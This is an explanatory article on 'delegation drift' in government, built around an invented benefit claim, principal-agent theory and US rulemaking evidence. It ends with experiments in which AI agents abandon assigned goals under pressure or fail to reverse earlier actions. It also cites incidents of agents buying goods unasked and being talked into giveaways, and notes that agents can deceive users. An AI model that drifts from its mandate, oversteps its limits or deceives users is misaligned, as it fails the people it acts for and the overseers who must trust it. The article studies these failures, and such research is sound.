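# Delegation drift in public-sector AI: how officials and AI systems come to depart from what their principals intended

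## What delegation drift is and who delegates to whom

Delegation drift is a growing gap between what those at the top of a chain of delegation authorised and what those further down do, where no one entitled to approve the gap has approved it. In government, a legislature passes a law, a ministry turns the law into guidance and budgets, officials apply the guidance to individual cases, and private suppliers build the software those officials use. Some governments are now adding AI agents to this chain. These are AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching a database, requesting a missing document and drafting a letter. The term "delegation drift" is recent and is related to two others. Political scientists use "bureaucratic drift" to describe an agency's policy departing from what the enacting legislature intended, and "goal drift" means an AI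 agent's departure, during a task, from the goal given in its instructions.

### A benefit claim on its way down the chain

In an invented case, Joan Pritchard, a school cleaner, has rheumatoid arthritis. On good days she works a full shift, but on bad days she cannot hold a mop. She claims a sickness benefit. The statute entitles anyone who cannot work reliably to a weekly payment and requires officials to consider all the evidence a claimant sends.

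The ministry needs a workable test for the word "reliably", so its guidance tells officials to look for medical evidence of limits on most days of the month. It has also promised the treasury a decision on every claim within eight weeks. The regional office manager is responsible for meeting that deadline and gives each caseworker a weekly number of claims to close. Joan's caseworker has thirty files open and begins each one with a summary from an AI agent. A supplier built the agent under a contract with the ministry, which specifies a tool that finds the medical evidence in a file, requests whatever is missing and recommends an outcome. As specified, the agent collects two consultants' letters, both written after appointments on good days. It leaves out four pages in which Joan's sister describes her bad days, because a relative's letter is not medical evidence. The caseworker reads the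 summary, agrees with the recommendation and refuses the claim.

No one in this example disobeyed an instruction, but "all the evidence" became "the medical evidence" somewhere between the statute and the contract, without anyone voting on the change. Real chains of delegation can be as long. In the United States, the Secretary of Health and Human Services delegated powers over new drug applications to the Commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration, who delegated them to career officials in 33 positions.

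The vocabulary for such chains comes from principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study how one party acts for another. The principal is the person or body that hands over a task and is entitled to say what it is for. Theorists call the party that receives the task the agent, but "delegate" is clearer here because "AI agent" has its own meaning. A delegate can be an official, an agency, a supplier or an AI system. Most parties in a chain are both principal and delegate. Joan's caseworker, for example, is the manager's delegate and the AI agent's principal. The principal gives the delegate a mandate, which consists of the purpose of the task, the limits on means, and the people and cases it covers.

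### Drift, error, misuse and approved change

Joan's refusal does not by itself show drift. For that, the gap has to grow. Suppose that in the system's first month its summaries mentioned relatives' letters in nine files out of ten where the claimant had sent one, that eighteen months later they did so in two out of ten, and that nobody in the ministry had decided on the change. That would be delegation drift. If the AI agent had instead attached a stranger's scan to Joan's file and handled the next file correctly, it would have made a one-off error. A caseworker who used the system to look up a neighbour's medical history would be misusing it, because the search serves no part of the task. (The line is less clean where an official does the task itself, but in the way that suits him; political scientists generally count that as drift.)

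An approved change is harder to distinguish from drift because the behaviour can look identical. If the legislature amended the statute so that only medical evidence counted, the AI agent's summaries would become faithful without a word changing. An observer therefore needs a record of what the principal authorised as well as a record of what the delegate did. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses this comparison in its formal definition of drift. For each delegation, the monitoring system keeps a set of pairs, each joining a class of tool to a type of action. This set is called the envelope. Drift occurs when the envelope expands without a recorded new grant of authority, for example when the AI agent writes to a file for the first time or opens a more sensitive class of data. An AI agent told to summarise fourth-quarter sales is within scope when it reads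 the sales spreadsheet. If it later starts sharing files and no one has widened its authority, it has drifted.

A machine can check this definition, which is an advantage, but it covers only widening. Joan's AI agent passed on less of what it had and never gained a new tool. A definition for public services has to include delegates that narrow a task as well as those that stretch it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) comes closer with its account of agency loss, the general term for a delegate's departure from what its principal authorised or expected. In that account, the departure may be in the goal, the authority exercised, the constraints, or how the delegate carries out the task over time.

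Records of real failures support distinguishing drift from simple overreach. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 overlapping types of failure. One type, the boundary violation, covers 261 incidents in which the system did more than the user asked within the current task. In one of them, a journalist asked a shopping assistant only to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. Behavioural drift over repeated interaction is a separate type. In the paper's example, customers talked an AI agent running a vending business into giveaways and zero prices over three weeks, until the venture went broke. During those weeks someone could have compared the agent's prices with the first day's, but the egg purchase was complete before anyone could have noticed a trend.

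A system can also be wrong from the start. New York City launched a chatbot, MyCity, to guide business owners through local rules, and it told them, among other things, that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to inadequate testing on the local task before launch. On that account, the harm came from a bad handover and did not require any drift.

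### Three points of handover

*New development* (2026), an article in *Public Money and Management* about governments adopting AI agents, uses the term "delegation drift" for a problem in three kinds of relationship: "trust delegation" from a human user to an AI agent, "hierarchical delegation" from senior officials to junior officials who work with AI agents, and "contractual delegation" from government officials to the private firms that develop the AI. The article argues that drift may arise in each because the delegate knows more than the principal and has different goals, and that this creates new gaps in accountability. The scheme is conceptual, and the article does not measure how often drift happens in any of the three.

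In Joan's case the user is the caseworker, and the work he hands to the AI agent looks clerical. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, note that an AI agent compiling evidence inevitably makes small discretionary decisions about what to include and how to present it. Kolt (2026), writing on the law of agency, likewise lists discretionary authority among the problems that AI agents raise, along with unequal information and loyalty. Departments have tended instead to separate processing from decisions. According to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), the UK's Department for Work and Pensions maintained at the time that it used automation for rules-based processing steps and never for the benefit decisions themselves. Choosing which pages a caseworker sees would be classed as processing, but in the case of the sister's letter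 that choice settled the claim.

Managers have delegated to caseworkers for as long as bureaucracies have existed. Now the manager's instruction reaches Joan through both a caseworker and an AI agent, and the count of closed claims on the manager's screen does not show which of them read the claims.

The supplier's duties come from a contract rather than the statute. If the contract specifies medical evidence, a supplier that delivers a tool for finding medical evidence has met its obligations. Often the supplier has also delegated part of the work. Rystrøm and colleagues note in their typology that when a system runs on a large language model, outside firms usually control the training and the design, and the public body can no longer fully inspect either. Legal responsibility is harder to transfer. According to a commentary in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, section 2 of the UK's Social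 Security Act 1998 permits computers to make benefit decisions but presumes that a human remains responsible for their operation. The commentary adds that a court might find an unlawful delegation of authority where no human decision-maker oversees the system.

Two links fall outside this scheme. The first, from legislature to ministry, comes before all three interfaces, and the literature on bureaucratic drift covers it. The second is from one AI agent to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) predicts that AI agents will increasingly act as delegates of other AI agents whose objectives may be unknown, although it says most present systems arguably have no hidden agenda. This could reach public services through systems like Bürokratt, an Estonian government chatbot now gaining a language model. Its planners want it eventually to coordinate the AI agents of separate agencies.

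### Whose intention counts

So far we have measured drift against the statute, but we could also measure it against what the people in Joan's chain want. The minister may have campaigned on lower spending, the manager wants claims closed in eight weeks, and Joan wants her sister's letter read. A summary that drops the letter helps the manager and may suit the minister, but it falls short of what Joan wants and what the statute requires. Whether it counts as drift or loyal service therefore depends on which standard is used.

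Economists use the terms multiple principal problem and common agency for cases where one delegate answers to several principals who want different things and do not all know the same facts. When the US Congress and the White House press an agency in opposite directions, the agency has more freedom to side with either, case by case. Each principal may also rely on the other to monitor the agency.

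Democratic legitimacy is one reason to start with the statute. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) identifies the legitimate implementation of legislation as one of bureaucracy's two purposes and makes legitimacy depend on every human decision-maker being answerable to elected officials. Implementing the law and answering to elected officials can conflict, since an earlier legislature may have passed the law while the current minister took office after a more recent election. Most legal systems resolve such conflicts by ranking the sources of authority, and the same ranking can be used to judge drift. The enacted law sets the outer limits of the mandate, lawful ministerial instructions fill in the details, and a manager's targets count only so far as they fit within both. Joan is not a principal in her own claim, although as a voter she belongs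 to the public for whom the whole chain acts. The mandate includes her entitlement and her right to have all her evidence considered.

Any claim of drift has to specify what the drift is from, because studies use different baselines. Experiments on AI agents usually measure departure from the goal in the agent's instructions, so an agent could score perfectly even if the instructions themselves had departed from the law. From here on, drift means departure from the mandate in the ranked sense, and findings based on another measure are labeled.

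The default does not settle every dispute. Legislators sometimes choose a word like "reliably" because they could not agree on a stricter one. The mandate then allows several readings, and a delegate has drifted only if its conduct fits none of them. The default also does not guarantee that the principal is a good standard for judging the delegate. In *Predicting Public Sector Accountability*, Schillemans and Busuioc (2015) observe that the idea of the drifting agent has guided research on accountability, and argue that principal-agent theory is a limited guide to how accountability develops. Their subtitle moves from "agency drift" to "forum drift". A forum is the body to which a delegate must account.

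### How small losses compound

A chain can lose much of a mandate without any large failure. Joan's claim passed through four handovers on the main line: legislature to ministry, ministry to manager, manager to caseworker, caseworker to AI agent. If each independently preserved 95% of the intent, the share surviving at the end would be

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81,

or about 81%. This is an illustration and not a measurement. No one has put a percentage on the intent that survives a real handover, and it is not obvious what the unit would be.

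The figure can be read as a count of claims. If each of four handovers spoils five claims in every hundred, between 80 and 95 remain intact at the end, depending on whether each handover spoils a different five or the same five. Assuming that the errors are independent gives a result near the bottom of that range. The count also assumes that no later link repairs an earlier loss, but a caseworker who opens the full file does repair such losses. For 95% of claims to survive four independent handovers, each handover would have to preserve about 98.7%.

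The 81% describes a chain at one moment. Drift is how that figure changes over time, and it can be hard to see from inside the chain. If every handover slipped from 95% to 94% in a year, each manager would see a drop of one point, while the share surviving the whole chain would fall from about 81% to about 78%.

### The gap in the evidence

Very little research has observed AI agents at work inside government. For their typology of June 2026, Rystrøm and colleagues took the most-cited papers of each year from 2019 to 2025 in leading journals of public administration and digital government, and kept the 91 that treated AI as a subject of study. They sorted the systems in those papers into five classes:

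- hand-coded systems, whose rules programmers write;
- glass-box systems, which learn rules from data that experts can still inspect;
- black-box systems, whose learned rules resist inspection;
- general-purpose systems, such as large language models;
- agentic systems, which pursue complex goals with some autonomy and act on their surroundings.

Black-box systems were the most common subject, covered in 19 papers, while 11 papers examined general-purpose systems. No paper studied an agentic system. Another 50 papers (55%) gave too little detail to tell what kind of system they had studied.

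The count of zero may miss newer or less-cited studies, because agentic systems only began to emerge in 2023 and a sample chosen by citations puts recent work at a disadvantage, as the typology acknowledges. Still, the research that shapes the field concerns other kinds of system, and its findings do not automatically apply to agentic ones. An AI agent that works across several databases without review at each step lacks the point of accountability that exists when an official can review each answer from a chatbot.

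Laboratory tests do not supply the missing evidence. In a separate study, Rystrøm and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. Benchmarks are the standard task sets that developers use to score AI systems. The study looked for realistic, linked tasks from the public sector and for scores that included cost and fairness as well as performance, and no benchmark met all the criteria. Incident collections miss failures that no one reports publicly. Wang and colleagues caution that their counts therefore cannot measure how common a failure is in use, and a slow narrowing like the one in Joan's case is unlikely to make the news.

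Claims about delegation drift in government rest on political science about officials and agencies, experiments with AI agents conducted mostly outside government, and records of older government systems. Applying any of this evidence to an official who works with an AI agent requires inference, which is weakest where the agent acts longest without review.

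## Why a delegate can depart from a mandate

Principal-agent theory starts from two problems that arise in almost any delegation. The delegate knows things the principal does not, which economists call hidden information, and does things the principal cannot see, which they call hidden action. Hidden information can exist before the handover. For example, a job applicant knows better than the employer how competent he is, so the employer may hire the wrong person. Hidden action comes afterwards, when the employer cannot tell whether the new recruit is doing the work. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) attributes this difficulty to the cost of direct monitoring and the risk that performance figures mislead. Both problems get worse as principals delegate more complex work and allow more discretion.

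Joan Pritchard's refused claim involves both. Her caseworker can find out what is in the file, but in practice his manager cannot. The manager also cannot tell whether the caseworker read the file, because the manager sees only a count of closed claims.

### When a self-interested delegate obeys

Suppose a delegate cares only about his own costs and benefits. Let g be what he gains by departing from the mandate, p the chance that someone detects the departure, and F the penalty he then pays. He obeys when

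p × F ≥ g.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading Joan's file in full takes an extra hour, which the caseworker values at £15. The manager rechecks two files in every hundred, and a caseworker caught skipping pages loses a £500 bonus. The expected penalty is 0.02 × £500 = £10, so he skips the pages. If the manager rechecks three files in every hundred, the expected penalty rises to £15 and he reads them. Raising the bonus to £750 would have the same effect.

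Hidden information lowers p, the chance of detection, because a checker who works from the same summary as the caseworker may not notice a skipped page. If checkers catch half of the departures they look at, rechecking three files in a hundred gives a detection rate of 1.5% and an expected penalty of £7.50, and the caseworker goes back to skipping pages. Governments also have limited room to raise the penalty, F, because civil-service rules protect most officials' careers from their political superiors.

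The condition describes a delegate with no conscience and no particular dislike of risk. A cautious delegate will obey at a lower expected penalty, and many officials read the file because it is their job. The condition therefore predicts any one person's conduct poorly, but it identifies the quantities a principal can try to change.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

A principal can raise the chance of detecting a departure by inspecting the delegate's work or by giving others a way to complain. In the 1980s the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called these methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms". On a police patrol, legislators look for departures by reading reports, questioning officials and commissioning field studies. With a fire alarm, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups report a departure, and they act when someone does. McCubbins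 and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms because this method takes less of their time.

A random patrol gives every file the same chance of inspection, whereas an alarm depends on what the injured person knows. Joan can appeal against her refusal, but she can complain about her sister's letter only if she learns that the summary left it out. A claimant who receives money by mistake has no reason to complain, so a department that relies on alarms will hear far more about wrongful refusals than about wrongful awards. Critics add that complaints may never reach a legislator and that some complainants are not truthful.

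Delegates can also make it harder for others to raise the alarm. When US agencies write regulations under a statute, they normally publish a proposal and invite comments. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* describes research by the political scientist Potter, who finds that agencies under pressure from interest groups propose complicated rules and keep the process short, which helps them avoid scrutiny from lobbyists and other branches of government.

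### Drift that survives detection

Even a principal who sees a departure may be unable to reverse it. The classic account of bureaucratic drift comes from McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast. Their 1987 article treated political control of agencies as a principal-agent problem, in which elected officials hand considerable policymaking power to unelected ones and have limited resources for monitoring how they use it. Their 1989 article, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, examined Congress's 1977 revision of the Clean Air Act. In their theory, lawmakers must agree with one another to correct an agency through new legislation, a difficulty that better monitoring would not remove.

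For example, suppose the rules for a sickness benefit can be placed on a scale from 0, where almost anyone can claim it, to 10, where almost nobody can. The law sets policy at 4. Two chambers must both agree to any amendment, and one prefers 3 while the other prefers 6. The agency that runs the benefit prefers 8. Each of the three prefers outcomes closer to its own preferred point and can see what the others do.

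If the agency ran the benefit at 8, both chambers would prefer 6 and would amend the law. At 7, they could still agree on an amendment. The chamber that prefers 6 would accept anything between 5 and 7, the chamber that prefers 3 would accept anything lower than 7, and they might settle on 5.5. At 6, however, the first chamber has exactly what it wants and will block any amendment. The second chamber cannot amend the law alone, even though the benefit is now three points from its ideal instead of one. So the agency chooses 6, a drift of 2 from the law's 4.

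Although nothing in this example is hidden, the drift survives because one of the principals prefers it to the law it helped to pass. The agency's freedom depends on how far apart the principals' preferences are. It would have to stop at 5 if the second chamber preferred 5, but if that chamber preferred 9, the agency could run the benefit at 8, its own ideal, with a drift of 4. Legislating also takes time and political effort. If the burden of passing an amendment were equivalent to one point on the line for each chamber, the agency could go as far as 7. The chamber that prefers 6 would have no reason to agree to an amendment, because it could gain at most one point, which would only offset the burden.

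The example leaves out the courts, which can hold an agency to the statute without a new vote. This is easiest when the statute is clear. But if it uses a vague word like "reliably", a judge might accept 6 as a fair reading, and then there would be no drift.

A legislative chamber that foresees the agency's move can bargain for protection when the law is passed. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast distinguish oversight, which includes monitoring, rewards and punishments, from administrative procedures, such as requirements to consult or to publish evidence. On their account, lawmakers can choose procedures that favour the groups the law is supposed to help, a tactic known as stacking the deck. Balla's 1998 article, *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tested this on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors.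 The agency was more responsive to physicians who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was meant to benefit. The study covers one agency and one reform, and Balla cautions that the result does not show that Congress had little influence. It is still evidence against assuming that a comment procedure keeps an agency close to what the legislature wanted.

### Measured work and heavy caseloads

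Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a principal can also cause a departure by rewarding good work. In the simplest version of their model, a delegate divides his effort between two tasks, only one of which the principal can measure, and finds an hour on either equally hard. If the principal pays for measured output, only extra work on the measured task earns him more, so he moves his effort there. When the unmeasured task matters enough, the principal may do best to pay a flat salary. The effect depends on the tasks competing for the delegate's time, and it weakens when doing one well makes the other easier.

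The tasks do compete in Joan's office. Suppose her caseworker has 36 hours a week for claims, and a quick pass through a file takes one hour while a full reading takes two. If he closes q claims, where q is between 18 and 36, he has time to read 36 − q of them in full. At a quota of 18 claims he can read every file in full, at 24 he can read 12, and at 30 only six. Each claim the manager adds to the quota removes one full reading, and the manager's figures show only the number of claims closed.

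Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) argues that officials can depart from a mandate even when nothing rewards them for it. Frontline officials such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers have more cases than they have time for, and considerable freedom in handling each one. They cope by developing routines, such as sorting people into types, asking standard questions and rationing their attention. Lipsky claims that these routines, taken together, are the policy the public actually receives, even where they differ from the statute, so frontline officials make policy even when none of them intends to.

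Raising the penalty F would not solve this, because reading thirty files in full takes sixty hours and the official's week has only 36. A manager who punishes either unread files or missed quotas will get more of the other. Officials would keep some discretion even if they had time to spare because, as Lipsky and the organisation theorist Herbert Simon both argued, nobody can write instructions for every case an official will meet.

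### Evidence from US rulemaking

The most detailed empirical evidence on whether a delegate's own preferences affect government work comes from US rulemaking. *Personnel is Policy* (Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues, 2025) links 35,657 federal rules from 1997 to 2023 to the 14,848 officials listed as responsible for them, and those officials to voter registration records. It identifies a party affiliation for 56% of the officials, of whom 63% were Democrats, 21% Republicans and 16% independents. It counts an official as aligned when he belongs to the president's party.

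A simple comparison of aligned and misaligned officials would be misleading if agencies assigned them different kinds of rules. The study therefore compared the same rule as the share of aligned officials working on it changed, and the same officials as they worked under presidents of different parties. For speed, it also compared each rule with others that the same agency had begun in the same month. The table gives the estimated difference between a rule whose officials are all aligned and one whose officials are all misaligned.

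| Outcome | Average | Difference with aligned officials |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing the rule in a given month | 3.8% | 0.35 percentage points higher |
| Length of White House review, where one takes place | 71 days | about 7 days shorter |
| Share of public comments opposing the rule | 36% | 3.8 percentage points lower |
| Words per sentence in the amended regulation | 57.6 | about 1.5 fewer |
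| Major rules challenged in court | 25% | 7 to 9 percentage points lower |

The first row amounts to a completion rate about 9% higher. The court estimate is the least stable, rising to 27.5 percentage points when the comparison is limited to the same teams of officials, but that comparison covers only 439 rules. All the figures come from slides for a May 2025 conference. Bellodi and colleagues report the same pattern in their March 2026 working paper, issued through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER): rules under misaligned officials take longer, are wordier, attract more negative comments and are more likely to end up in court.

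The study is good evidence that officials' politics affect their work, but weaker evidence of drift. It measures delay and quality, and does not test whether a rule's content departed from what anyone wanted. It also judges alignment by the president's party rather than the statute, so an official can become misaligned overnight when the presidency changes hands. A misaligned official may be slow but still faithful to the law. Some political scientists distinguish "slack", meaning less effort than the principal wants, from drift in the policy itself, and most of these results look more like slack.

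The reason misaligned officials are slower is also unsettled. An earlier study, *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023), followed federal officials from 1997 to 2019. Cost overruns on procurement contracts were 8% above the average when the supervising officer was misaligned, according to the working-paper abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Ideology and performance in public organizations* (2021). The economists interpret this as a sign that officials are less motivated when they disagree with their political leaders. If so, the reduced effort would be hidden action without any plan to obstruct.

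Feinstein and Wood (2023) offer a different reading. They studied agencies whose political appointees and civil servants stand far apart ideologically, and found that these agencies take longer over rules and accept comments filed late. The extra time lets the appointees consult outside experts who share their politics. Divided agencies were no less successful at seeing proposed rules through to the end, which is hard to square with sabotage. In this account, part of the delay comes from principals who do not trust their delegates. (Feinstein and Wood also found that divided agencies write shorter rules, whereas Bellodi and colleagues found wordier ones under misaligned officials. The two studies define misalignment differently, and a short rule can have long sentences.)

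A president's plans can also fail because officials lack the time or skill to carry them out. Bednar (2025) drew on a survey of federal executives, more than 115 million personnel records and over 5,000 rulemakings from three presidencies, and concluded that insufficient capacity keeps presidents from implementing their agendas. Lipsky described the same problem lower in the hierarchy. A lack of capacity probably does not explain the gap in speed that Bellodi and colleagues found, because they compared rules within the same agency, but it may explain a good deal of delay that a minister would blame on disloyalty.

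Bellodi and colleagues estimate that excluding misaligned officials would remove 36% of the expertise from the rulemaking process. Agencies in the study chose officials far more for their expertise than for their politics. A match in subject raised an official's chance of receiving a given rule by about seven percentage points, from a base of 0.4%, while political alignment raised it by less than 0.05 points. An expert was available for 75% of rules, but an expert from the president's party was available for only 57%. Bellodi and colleagues also point out that misaligned officials may dampen sharp partisan swings, so the effect on public welfare is unclear.

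### What carries over to software

An AI agent draws no salary and has no career to protect, so the compliance condition has no obvious values for g and F. Kolt extends this point to incentives in general, from profit shares to fines. Incentives work by tying a self-interested person's fortunes to the principal's, and an AI agent arguably has no self-interest. Developers might build it in, but an AI agent that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, which is the problem that incentives are supposed to solve.

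Kolt also thinks that incentives often address the wrong problem, because human agents (in the economist's sense) tend to cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it through incompetence, especially on tasks unlike those in their training. For example, a customer-service system may misstate the company's policy when asked an unfamiliar question. However, Kolt describes the evidence that AI agents pursue something like self-interest as limited but growing, and notes that they can deceive users and withhold information. Private companies also build the most advanced AI agents, and an agent with no interests of its own may still serve those of its supplier.

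Hidden information is a problem with AI agents much as it is with human ones. A department that buys a general-purpose assistant may not know whether it can handle benefit files, and after a year of use may still not know how well it has handled them. Kolt observes that goals that are hard to specify in advance also tend to be hard to measure afterwards. The common law requires a human agent to tell the principal about facts that matter to the task. Applying that duty to an AI agent would require establishing what the system "knows", and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to do that.

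Incomplete instructions are a problem for AI agents too. Kolt uses the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. The instruction does not specify the platform, the customers to approach or the acceptable sales methods, so the agent has to use its discretion. Under the law of agency, a human in this position is expected to infer reasonably what the principal wants and sometimes to ask. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, which would make them more likely to ask. However, every question returns some of the work to the principal, and a caseworker with thirty files will not want to answer many.

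The other models carry over in part. Software does not ration its effort as a tired caseworker does, so Holmström and Milgrom's mechanism does not apply directly. But a similar result can occur when developers omit a goal from the system's objective, because a capable system may then achieve the measurable goal at the expense of the omitted one. The spatial model's explanation of why drift persists does not depend on what caused the drift. An AI agent need not prefer 8 or any other point, but if its design happens to produce decisions at 5.5, the two chambers will be as unable to agree on a correction as if an agency had chosen 5.5 deliberately.

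Kolt argues that agency theory is useful because the economics shows where a principal is vulnerable and the common law offers tested principles for responding. The theory's limits go beyond incentives, since monitoring and enforcement may also work badly on systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. The argument is conceptual, and many of its examples come from commerce. In a government department, penalties can still influence the people around the AI agent, including the supplier under contract, the manager and the caseworker.

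### What officials contribute besides obedience

Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that bureaucracy depends on its officials being moral agents, meaning that others can hold them responsible for what they do. The sociologist Max Weber described the ideal official as carrying out an order as though he agreed with it. Officials give up some freedom to act on their own convictions in exchange for secure careers and little personal blame so long as they follow the rules. This bargain holds because people care about their rank, income and liberty, so superiors and courts can discipline those who break it.

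Schmitz and Bryson argue that an AI system cannot be a party to this bargain. Developers can make a system respond to rewards, but they or its operators can just as easily remove that response or delete the memory it depends on. Switching off a faulty system protects the public, but it does not punish the system. Some philosophers would still call such a system a moral agent that is accountable but not responsible. Schmitz and Bryson see little value in that usage, because a bureaucracy needs members whom the prospect of a penalty will reliably deter.

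They also view discretion more favourably than principal-agent theory usually does. Following the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they hold that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle. Installing the same AI system in every office could remove that variety. If one caseworker in ten always reads relatives' letters, some claimants get the full consideration the statute promises, and a colleague may start to wonder why other claimants do not. If one AI agent prepares every file and leaves the letters out, staff have no such difference to notice within the office. A ministry that removes discretion to gain consistency may therefore lose a check, because discretion can help expose drift as well as allow it.

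Schmitz and Bryson want responsibility to stay with people who can verify a system's work from its inputs and outputs, even if they cannot follow its inner workings. Their example is a system that highlights the disputed points in two documents, which an official can check against the originals. They think such checks are always feasible in a bureaucracy, as long as people can read both the law that goes in and the decisions that come out. They do not conclude that governments should avoid AI.

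Even when a fault can be detected, checking for it may take too much time, particularly when the fault is an omission. Joan's caseworker can quickly confirm that the summary quotes her consultants correctly, but he has to read the whole file to confirm that it has left out nothing relevant. He has time to do that for only six of the thirty claims in his quota.

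## How AI agents lose an assigned goal during long tasks

An AI agent can stop pursuing its assigned goal partway through a task, even though it has time to read every page and nobody pays it to close claims. Joan Pritchard's caseworker, by contrast, skips pages because he runs out of hours. The evidence on AI agents comes from experiments that measure goal drift rather than departure from a mandate, and none of them used an agency's real casework.

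### What an AI agent carries through a task

At each step of a task, the software around an AI agent's language model sends the model a written record of the task so far. The model generates the next action from that record and does not normally learn while it works. The record opens with the system prompt, the standing instructions that set the goal. The rest consists of messages from users, results from tools such as a database search, and the model's own earlier outputs. When the record grows too long, the software may replace the older parts with a summary.

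During a long task, an AI agent's instructions stay the same length while the record of its work below them grows. Suppose an agent managed Joan's claim for several months, from application to appeal. The instruction to consider all the evidence would fill one line at the top, followed by perhaps twenty entries in which the agent had set aside a letter because no doctor wrote it. If another letter then arrived from Joan's sister, the agent would have one instruction to consider it and twenty examples of setting such letters aside.

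Those entries influence what the agent does next because much of a language model's training consists of predicting the most likely continuation of a text. If someone in the text has set aside twenty letters, the most likely continuation is that they set aside the next one too. The same tendency is useful when a user teaches a model a new task by showing it a few examples.

### A trading fund under pressure

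Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) describe their study, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, as the first comprehensive evaluation of goal drift over long tasks. They made a language model the portfolio manager of a fictional hedge fund. At each step, representing one quarter of a year, the agent received a budget and a list of shares, and could look up companies' carbon emissions and trade shares. Its instructions set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. No portfolio could do both, because the fast-growing companies were also the heavy emitters.

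The study tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. Each model ran 20 times in every setting, with a different random seed (a number that fixes the chance elements of a run) each time. In the first test, messages pressured the agent over 30 steps, but none told it to change its goal. An agent with the emissions goal, for example, received emails from pension funds complaining about poor returns and read articles about competitors that had dropped their environmental rules. Colleagues distracted it with technical questions, and once it began to drift, it read news praising the fund's new direction.

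The drift score compares each run with a baseline run, in which the agent pursues the same goal without pressure. The researchers work out what share of the available budget goes into shares that fit the goal in each run, and subtract:

drift through action = baseline share − observed share.

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in line with the goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The maximum is 1. Both shares cover the whole run, so an agent that drifts early and then recovers still has a positive score. Negative results count as zero, so an agent whose share is 0.1 above its baseline in one run and 0.1 below it in the next averages 0.05, even though its average share equals the baseline. Very small scores may therefore be noise.

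When the instructions simply told the agent to maximise profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and the two more capable models drifted most, scoring above 0.9. With the emissions goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the models' own preferences or from the wording of the two sets of messages. They noticed that appeals to helpfulness or honesty worked best. An email about the needs of pensioners influenced the agents more than a blunt demand.

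Stronger instructions reduced drift in every case. In these instructions, the researchers told the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore emissions. Every baseline run also used this stronger wording, so the scores of 0.51 to 0.93 reflect both the messages and the weaker instructions. Some of that drift may also be a defensible reading of a vague goal, since a human manager told only to maximise profits might consider an angry investor relevant. The researchers tried to rule this out by using arguments unrelated to the assigned goal.

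A ministry could rarely use wording so focused on one goal. In Joan's case, the instructions would have to account for both the statute and the eight-week deadline.

### A temporary goal that has to end

Governments sometimes suspend a normal goal for a while, for example to clear a backlog. Arike and colleagues tested a similar situation with an agent whose lasting goal was to minimise emissions. The agent first had to maximise profit until its fund held $5 billion, then immediately return to its lasting goal and sell its high-emission shares. Nobody told the agent when the fund reached $5 billion, so it had to keep checking. The temporary phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps. By step 64, the record averaged about 91,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers scored the ten steps after the temporary phase.

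All four models drifted more after longer temporary phases, even with the stronger instructions, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps with no messages pressuring it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through action in 240 runs.

A separate score measures drift through inaction. It is the fraction of the final portfolio still in high-emission companies minus the same fraction in the baseline run. If 30% remains in those companies and the baseline is 5%, the score is 0.25. Scores for inaction were consistently higher than scores for action. Without added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right shares, but it left more of the old ones unsold the longer the temporary phase had lasted.

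A manager in a benefits office could easily miss the same pattern by checking only new decisions. Suppose a ministry told an AI agent to rely on medical letters alone until a backlog cleared, then go back to reading everything and reopen the refusals it had rushed. An agent that behaved like Haiku would handle new claims properly but leave the old refusals in place.

For any given model and phase length, the 20 runs behind each of these scores all continued from one recording of the temporary phase, so they do not measure how much the result would vary with a different history.

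### Length or imitation

A longer record also contains more examples of the agent's earlier behaviour, and either the length or the examples could cause drift. Arike and colleagues separated the two by editing the record. To test length, they replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower, except in Haiku's score for inaction. To test imitation, they kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool use with meaningless strings. Drift then rose with the number of meaningless replies.

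These results support imitation, rather than length alone, as the explanation for drift, but the researchers call them only suggestive. The models most prone to drift in the original test tended to be the most affected by the strings, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The strings are also a poor substitute for a rival goal, because an agent that copies gibberish cannot trade and so receives the maximum drift score without pursuing any goal.

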